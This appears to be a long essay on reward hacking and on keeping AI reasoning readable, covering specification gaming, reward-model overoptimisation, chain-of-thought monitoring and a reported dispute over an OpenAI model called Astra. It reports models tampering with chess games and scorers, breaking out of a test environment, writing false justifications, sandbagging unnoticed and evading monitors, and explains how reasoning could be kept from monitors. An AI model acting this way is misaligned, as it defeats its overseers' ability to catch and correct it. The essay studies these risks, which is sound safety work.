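Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ greatly. Suppose an observer flips a coin she knows to be fair 100 times. The surprisal of the exact sequence she gets is 100 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because she learns nothing about the coin. Now suppose she thinks another coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, flips it once and gets tails. The surprisal is only 2 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit, because she now knows the coin is fair. Bayesian surprise is the better target for a machine scientist, because a machine that maximised surprisal could do very well by collecting noise.

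IBM used Bayesian surprise in Chef Watson, a 2013 program that looked for recipes that were both novel and pleasant. The program measured novelty by how much a new dish would change its model of existing recipes, but it relied on a database of human ratings for pleasantness. Krenn and Champion asked more than a hundred research group leaders to assess over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, and they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. For now, part of the objective has to come from human judgments.

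### Rewards where there is no final score

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, but most of what people want from AI doesn't. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems didn't move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

Their answer is that an agent connected to the world will find plenty of things to measure, such as costs, crop yields, exam results and energy consumption. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with what followed, the developer could adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, which can be written as

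- lower level: find the behaviour π that earns the most reward under the reward function r;
- upper level: choose r so that the resulting π gets the best feedback from the user.

They argue that a small amount of human feedback at the upper level could direct a large amount of independent learning at the lower one. They also see a safety benefit in people being able to correct a bad reward when they notice it going wrong, although they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Agents can also learn to game the signals.

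Another problem for the argument for discovery is that somebody has to decide that fitness means heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent that found a better idea of physical health would get no reward for it unless the idea also improved those numbers or pleased the user. The reward therefore brings in human concepts even if the agent's own reasoning contains none. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) makes the same basic point in describing Silver's new company, noting that in reinforcement learning the person training the model sets the reward.

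Experience is also much slower to collect outside a simulator. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three-day run, while a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton mention such delays as a natural limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The same delays would slow discovery by trial and error, and where experiments are slow, a record of what people have already learned is much more useful than it was in Go.

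Silver is betting that an agent can do without that record. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for one of the company's investors, says the system will use no pre-training and no imitation. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. But so far the public evidence for the plan comes mostly from the older DeepMind systems, and The Decoder reports that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models have a lot of potential.

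### Whether language confines thought or widens it

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum takes a far more favourable view of language, which he calls "the human superpower". It lets people learn from others who died long before they were born, combine pieces of old ideas into new ones, and imagine situations "that have never appeared in any human being's experience". Tenenbaum is not answering Silver and Sutton, but if he is right, a machine that gave up human language would lose some of the flexibility they want it to have.

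His group has tested part of this with small experiments. In one, people read a description of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped the table. A language model translated the same description into code for a physical simulation, which the researchers ran several times. The simulation's predictions matched people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model's had when both that model and the people worked from pictures. In another experiment, about the strength of athletes, the system could account for a factor nobody had prepared it for, such as a competitor with a stomach virus, by adding a new variable to its model.

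In these experiments, words help a system reason about situations that are new to it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language only restricts reasoning. But the experiments measure how closely a program matches ordinary human judgement, so they can't show that language leads to ideas beyond the human range.

Tenenbaum doesn't think that good reasoning happens mainly in words, though. He points out that infants and mice can model the world without language, and in his systems the language model mostly translates and retrieves while a separate program does the inference. His view of the medium of thought is therefore closer to Silver and Sutton's than his praise of language suggests, but his programs are written in code that a programmer can read. Silver and Sutton also include symbolic languages in their list of non-human languages for thought, so a machine could stop reasoning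 in English and still be readable. They don't say that their agents would choose a symbolic language, and they accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

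## The case against unconstrained search

A search that goes beyond what people would think of can find better answers than theirs, as AlphaGo Zero's did. It can also find answers that score highly but that nobody wanted, which is called specification gaming or "reward hacking". Many AI safety researchers think the benefit comes with this risk, because a search ranks options by a written objective that rarely includes everything its author cares about.

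A toy calculation shows why a wider search is riskier when the objective has a gap. Suppose one option in 10,000 is harmful but, because of the gap, scores higher than any sensible option. A program that draws 100 options at random has a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. With 10,000 draws, the chance is 63%. The program always picks the highest-scoring option, so if it finds a harmful one, it will choose it. A wider search is also more likely to find a brilliant option, but any harmful option it finds will score higher.

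### Goals with gaps in them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed much of this argument on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who gives an AI a goal U. Her own standard of what is good is V. Of all the options she can think of, π₁ scores highest on U, and it is also good by V, so she expects the AI to do π₁. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which includes a π₀ she never considered:

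E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

Here E[U | π] is the expected score on U if the AI carries out π. The programmer may have been right about every option she considered, but she wrongly assumed that the AI would choose only from those options.

In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an AI for improvements in how well it compresses the data from its senses. He expected this to lead to science and art, since finding a pattern in data makes the data easier to compress. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could earn more reward with a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Each stream would look like noise until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. *Missing the weird alternative*, which uses this example, suggests that people systematically overlook such options because they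 imagine goals being met in ways they would like.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds that the highest-scoring option will usually be an extreme one. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, once proposed giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiles regardless of size, and smaller faces leave room for more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the objective to extreme values.

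Obvious repairs to a badly specified goal often fail. Suppose a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room because its goal gives more credit for more water. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines to carry the rest. The owner then changes the goal to give full credit for four buckets and none for extra water. The machine can still raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99% by having helpers refill it repeatedly.

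In a passage quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard objected that a system better than people at recognising happiness would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. This objection is stronger now because language models can easily explain why such faces aren't what anybody meant. But a model can represent the difference between happiness and smiley faces and still act on a reward that doesn't depend on that difference.

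### Options people can't foresee, or recognise when shown

The programmer could try to list every option in advance. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the chessboard but not in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

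Superior intelligence can make a program unpredictable. Anybody who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program less competent than a person can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. The argument therefore applies to fairly simple programs, not only to imagined superintelligences.

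An agent is strongly uncontainable if people wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even when they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because she wouldn't know the facts that explain why it works. AlphaGo's move 37 was uncontainable only in a weaker sense, since Fan Hui soon saw its point.

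Testing a result can replace understanding only for the effects that somebody thought to test. The 11th-century householder could still switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but she would learn only about the temperature. Many 20th-century cooling systems used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and she would have had no reason to check for that.

### How far selection moves a system

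The damage from a flawed objective can be measured in a very simple kind of search called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Researchers measure how far this shifts the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)],

where π₀(x) is the probability that the model writes answer x, and π(x) is the probability that x is the answer after selection. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, D is zero.

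For best-of-n, D depends only on n, provided there are no ties. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst the model might write to 1 for the best. Before selection, every rank is equally likely. The best of n answers has the probability density n uⁿ⁻¹, so

D = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, and for n = 10,000 it gives 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21 nats. A hundred times as many samples adds only about 4.6 nats.

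In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how this kind of pressure affects quality. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" models to predict which of two answers the gold model would rate higher, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

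The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Write d for √D, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. The results fitted two formulas:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

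| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence D, in nats | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

With these values, picking the best of 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than picking the best of ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 it hardly beat chance. The gold score did not peak noticeably sooner when a larger model wrote the answers.

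Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the proxy becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it trained on. If longer answers were usually better in training, for example, the proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and heavy selection will then favour answers that are far too long. This is close to edge instantiation, although the extremes are mild. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random error, selection would keep bringing gains, though smaller ones than the proxy predicted.

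### What later work found

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on human preferences in one step, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived conditions under which over-optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce quality. It also introduced HedgeTune, which chooses how hard to optimise and did better than ordinary best-of-n.

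Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and more feedback raises it only slowly. If the gain grows as √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by just 1.4.

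Their experiments varied M over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

### When a flawed goal becomes a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause serious harm. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence,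 since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a change accepted.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the number of bits the written objective r̂ carries about the designer's true preferences r\*. On the right, p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. V† is the lowest acceptable value. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and spread of the true value when an agent optimises a goal unrelated to what people want. D is the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are those two numbers. The factor 1/p appears because a particular safe outcome may be out of reach, so the objective must identify many alternatives.

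This minimum depends heavily on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so a company would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly higher. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

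The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. People generalise much more freely, and a model trained on their writing may too. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against writing a safe goal case by case, but a weaker one against learning it from examples.

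Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish harm from underperformance. A result is detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent at all, and it becomes catastrophic as it approaches the value of a world whose state is unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the result is far from catastrophic. By analogy, the fall from 1.00 to 0.81 in the table isn't detrimental, since the answers are still better than the starting model's.

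### What searches have done in practice

Researchers encountered specification gaming long before language models. In digital evolution, a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps copying the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020, collects dozens of stories from people in the field.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to move fast, and some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Other researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed it could not walk without any foot contact, but the search found a way for it to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. This was a real solution that could be useful to a robot with damaged feet. The same kind of search produced both results,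 and telling which was a real solution required knowing what the researchers wanted.

Charles Ofria tested each new digital organism separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms then evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. When Ofria fixed this by making the test inputs look like normal ones, organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly only some of the time, and some of them passed the test.

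Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, now do similar things with software. In 2025, Palisade Research asked several models to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game without prompting, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work. Also in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see the scoring code, but in under 1% on a broader set of mostly software tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such trick matched the user's intentions, it answered no each time.

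Another 2025 test, ImpossibleBench, gave models programming tests that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. These rates come from tasks that make cheating easy or even necessary, so they are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test went outside the intended test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, they apparently did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

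### Whether strange reasoning is to blame

Defenders of free search can reply that the objective is at fault in all these cases, and the evidence supports them. Specification gaming does not require strange concepts or an unreadable medium. Digital evolution involves no reasoning, and best-of-n sampling over-optimises even though a normal language model wrote every candidate in ordinary words. AlphaGo Zero searched without human examples and caused no such trouble, because its makers wanted it to win at Go and that was its objective.

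This reply does not refute the argument about search. Most objectives outside games and formal proof have gaps, and a stronger search is more likely to find them. That is a reason to improve the objective or limit the search, but it does not directly support requiring machines to think as people do. A separate argument for readable reasoning is that it may help people notice gaming.

A second reply is that people cheat too. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, under pressure to meet sales targets. A dishonest programmer would also know the tricks in the 2025 tests, such as tampering with a chess game or a scoring program, so a model restricted to human ideas would still have many ways to cheat.

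People can prepare for familiar tricks by locking the test files and hiding the scoring code. Uncontainability still matters for tricks they can't imagine, because they can't prepare for those. There is little direct evidence of such tricks in current models, although researchers can only report the cheating they recognise.

Developers could remove the pressure altogether by training a model to imitate human actions and never rewarding outcomes. Marklund and colleagues note that this would lose a benefit of rewarding outcomes, which lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Other proposals are meant to keep some of that benefit, including quantilizers, which choose among actions a person might plausibly take, and schemes in which people approve each step.

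A more practical reply is to repair objectives as their gaps appear. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh feedback in k rounds, instead of optimising against one fixed proxy, would add βd ln k to the final score. Repair works best when failures are small and easy to see, like a chat assistant's overlong answers, but on the imagined power grid the first visible failure could be a blackout.

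## The case for reasoning that people can read, and what it costs

Someone has to notice that a model is exploiting a flawed objective before anyone can fix it, and the output alone often doesn't show this. A program that solves a problem and one that tricks the test can both pass, and the difference may be visible only in the reasoning the model wrote while working.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for protecting those notes. About forty researchers wrote it, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They argue that current models have to do their hardest thinking in text, which people can mostly read. They want developers to think carefully before making a change that would end this.

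### Why hard problems need written working

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. It passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which can combine a token's vector with those of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one to write.

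Information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. If the model has L layers, it can carry out at most L steps that depend on one another before it has to write something. A longer question gives it more to work on side by side, but doesn't lengthen the sequence. Writing a token does, because the model then reads that token in at the bottom of the stack. So the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is:

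- L, if the model answers at once;
- about L × (T + 1), if it first writes T tokens of working.

With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens of working, the limit rises from 100 steps to about 100,000.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on a sufficiently difficult task, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They add that people can understand this chain of thought by default, because the model learned to use language from human text. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but further training could make the chain of thought unreadable, since a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody else could decode.

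Models also write out their working on tasks where they don't need to. This working can reveal a lot to a monitor, but it is less dependable because a model could stop writing it without losing any ability. So the argument is strongest for harms that require long planning. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage and a model secretly copying itself to another computer probably require such planning, but they leave the question open. Some harms take hardly any thought. For example, an agent with authority to approve payments could approve a fraudulent one in a single step.

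### What a monitor can catch

The usual way of training reasoning models also helps. The developer rewards the final answer and does not reward or penalise the working. The model therefore gains nothing directly by making its working look acceptable, so its chain of thought can contain plans that the developer would penalise in an answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023.

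In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested whether reading a model's chain of thought helps to catch reward hacking. They gave coding tasks to OpenAI reasoning models such as o3-mini and had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the chains of thought. GPT-4o could catch far more cheating this way than by watching the actions and outputs alone. Some models state their intentions openly, and Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from earlier studies. The success of a weaker monitor also matters because developers may one day have to supervise systems more capable than any monitor they trust.

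OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended this work to 13 evaluations in 24 settings. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint. Some tests change one thing in the agent's surroundings and check whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, so researchers can check whether the monitor identifies the one the model used.

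The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), scores a monitor by

true positive rate × true negative rate.

The first factor is the fraction of cases with the property that are flagged by the monitor, and the second is the fraction of cases without it that are cleared. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because if a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. That monitor scores zero on this measure. One that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.25, and one that gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.81.

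OpenAI found that most of the models it tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions and outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Letting the monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the chain of thought. Scores were very low on one test, which concerned whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. When researchers asked a model afterwards whether it had done something dubious, its reasoning before the reply was more informative than the reply itself.

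### What the text leaves out

A model can reach its answer for a reason that never appears in its written reasoning. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer and looked at the cases where the hint influenced the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

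These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Still, a monitor looking for an improper influence needs some sign of it in the text, and an explanation that is faithful by another measure may not contain one.

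*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow a model's written reasoning, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer is written down. Separating the two is useful for monitoring because fluent English can leave out a deciding step that clumsy shorthand includes.

Training can damage either property. If developers reward a model for a chain of thought that looks harmless, the model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while behaving just as badly. Baker and colleagues found that this can happen, and it is the "obfuscation" in their title. Korbak and colleagues also worry about indirect pressure. Rewarding polite answers, for example, may make the chain of thought more polite too, because the same weights produce both.

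Even without such pressure, a model's reasoning can drift away from ordinary English if the developer rewards only correct answers, because nothing in that reward favors readable text. This had already happened in earlier experiments with outcome rewards.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in a required format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within one solution.

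DeepSeek's next model, R1, started from a few thousand readable examples. During training it also received a reward equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek reported that this language reward slightly reduced performance. In a later test on a smaller model, mathematics scores held up and coding scores fell a little. This is one of the few direct measurements of the performance loss from keeping reasoning readable, and the loss was small. However, a bilingual reader could have followed much of the original mixture of languages, so the test doesn't show how much performance a model would lose if it were kept from inventing a far more efficient notation.

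The reward is also a mild version of something Korbak and colleagues warn about, because it grades the reasoning itself. It seems less risky than grading for good intentions, because a model can reveal a plan to cheat and still get the reward, as long as it writes in consistent English.

### How much a word can carry

Silver and Sutton's doubt that human language is the best medium for thought has a numerical version, which supporters of latent reasoning often use. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a clear statement of it. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most

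log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

A model's internal vector of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as a single written token. On this view, a model that has to write down its thoughts can record only a small part of each one.

The calculation is correct, but it compares how much information vectors and tokens can hold, not how much is used. If a 5,000-number vector only ever records which of eight moves looks best, it carries 3 bits, and one written token could carry the same message. The size of a vector doesn't show how much of its content the next step of reasoning needs.

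Written tokens also carry less than their maximum. By the surprisal formula, a token that the model had already given a probability of one half carries only 1 bit. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 5,000 to 1. Later steps can also use the vectors that earlier tokens left in the layers below, but only the written token can take a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The bottleneck is therefore more limited in scope than the ratio suggests, and only experiments can show how much it slows a model down.

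### Reasoning without the words

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is the standard experiment on this. Shibo Hao and colleagues published it in December 2024. It changes one part of the usual procedure:

1. An ordinary model finishes with a vector at the top of its stack, turns it into probabilities, picks a token, and feeds that token's vector in at the bottom.
2. In its latent mode, Coconut skips the token and feeds the top vector straight back in as the next input.
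3. After a fixed number of these loops, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. They began with fully written solutions, replaced the first written step with latent vectors, then replaced the first two, and so on. At each stage, they trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so it had to learn to put information useful for that prediction into the vectors.

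The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and three sets of problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA test logical deduction, and ProsQA has many misleading paths, so the model has to plan ahead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems | No working | Written working | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| ProntoQA | 93.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
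| ProsQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |

Coconut did clearly worse than written reasoning on mathematics but clearly better on problems that needed planning. It also needed far fewer steps, generating about 14 tokens or vectors per problem on ProsQA, compared with 49 for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues' explanation is that writing out each step commits the model to one path, while a vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can drop the bad ones later.

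*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, gave this explanation a mathematical basis. They studied the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. They proved that a two-layer Transformer can solve it in D latent steps, where D is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between points in the network. The best known method for a fixed-depth Transformer that reasons in words needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. This is an advantage, but for one kind of problem. A less favourable analysis, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), found that disturbing Coconut's latent vectors often had little effect on its answers, and that the model tended to exploit shortcuts in its training data.

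Coconut also gives only limited support to the idea that dropping words frees a machine from human reasoning. Without the staged training on human-style solutions, its score on GSM8K fell to about 14%, below the score for answering with no working at all. So the model still needed written steps to learn to reason without words. The experiments also used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a large developer could gain today.

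Readable reasoning has another drawback, which OpenAI's December 2025 study measured directly. The company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal capability. In general, a smaller model could come close to a larger model that reasoned briefly by reasoning at length, and the smaller model was easier to monitor.

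Suppose the large model has five times as many parameters and writes 200 tokens, while the small one writes 2,000. Computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the small model uses about twice as much computing but gives a monitor ten times as much text. OpenAI calls this kind of extra computing a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out the extra time a user waits.

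### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

A developer can also lengthen the reasoning before each word and keep the words. A looped Transformer, or a model with "recurrent depth", does this by sending its internal vectors through the same layers several times. If it has *a* layers at the start, *m* layers in the loop and *b* layers at the end, then after k passes its depth is

a + k × m + b.

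In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a model with two starting layers, four looped layers and two final ones. When the looped layers run 32 times, the computation is 132 layers deep. This gives a company deeper computation from a smaller model, and the model can compute more before it writes anything.

The formula for dependent steps implies that a problem with 60,000 of them takes at least 600 tokens at a depth of 100, and at least 300 at a depth of 200. Doubling the depth therefore halves the number of tokens the model must write, and doubles the length of the problems it could solve without writing anything.

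This is why people were so alarmed when The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who wrote that Astra seemed able to "solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men had signed Korbak and colleagues' paper fourteen months earlier.

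Hashim reports that Pachocki denied that Astra's depth is more than twice GPT-4's, but didn't deny that it uses recurrence. Fortune (2026) reports that several other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of recurrence. If they are right, Astra still has to write down most of a long computation, and calling it a "neuralese" model is wrong.

But depth only sets an upper limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and a better-trained model may use the same depth far more effectively. GPT-4 could not solve hard competition problems without written working. If Astra can, and its depth has at most doubled, then most of the improvement probably came from something other than depth. Pachocki's figure is a fairly good answer to the complaint about architecture, but not to the complaint that Astra can do much more without writing.

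OpenAI's own tests support that second complaint. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), the technical documentation describes the decrease as "substantial".

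OpenAI also reported some reassuring findings. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes both points. He argues that a conspirator can still write train times in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as he never writes down why he is travelling. A model could likewise write out the harmless parts of a plan and keep only the purpose out of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz also observes that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading the model's chain of thought, so a drop in monitorability weakens that evidence. The notebook argument seems right to me in principle only when the revealing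 part of a plan is short.

 Many harmful plans probably meet that condition, since a purpose usually takes fewer steps to work out than the means.

### Why monitorability is falling

OpenAI's researchers and their critics disagree about what caused the drop. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, had since moved to OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes him as attributing the drop to "a jump in intelligence", not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

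Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains part of the fall, but he thinks the fall is too large for that alone. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and that the institute had little time for testing, so part of the jump may not be real.

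In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models. Researchers gave each model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Longer reasoning lowered compliance, and reinforcement learning cut one small open model's compliance by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

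Six months later, when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking managed only 1.7%.

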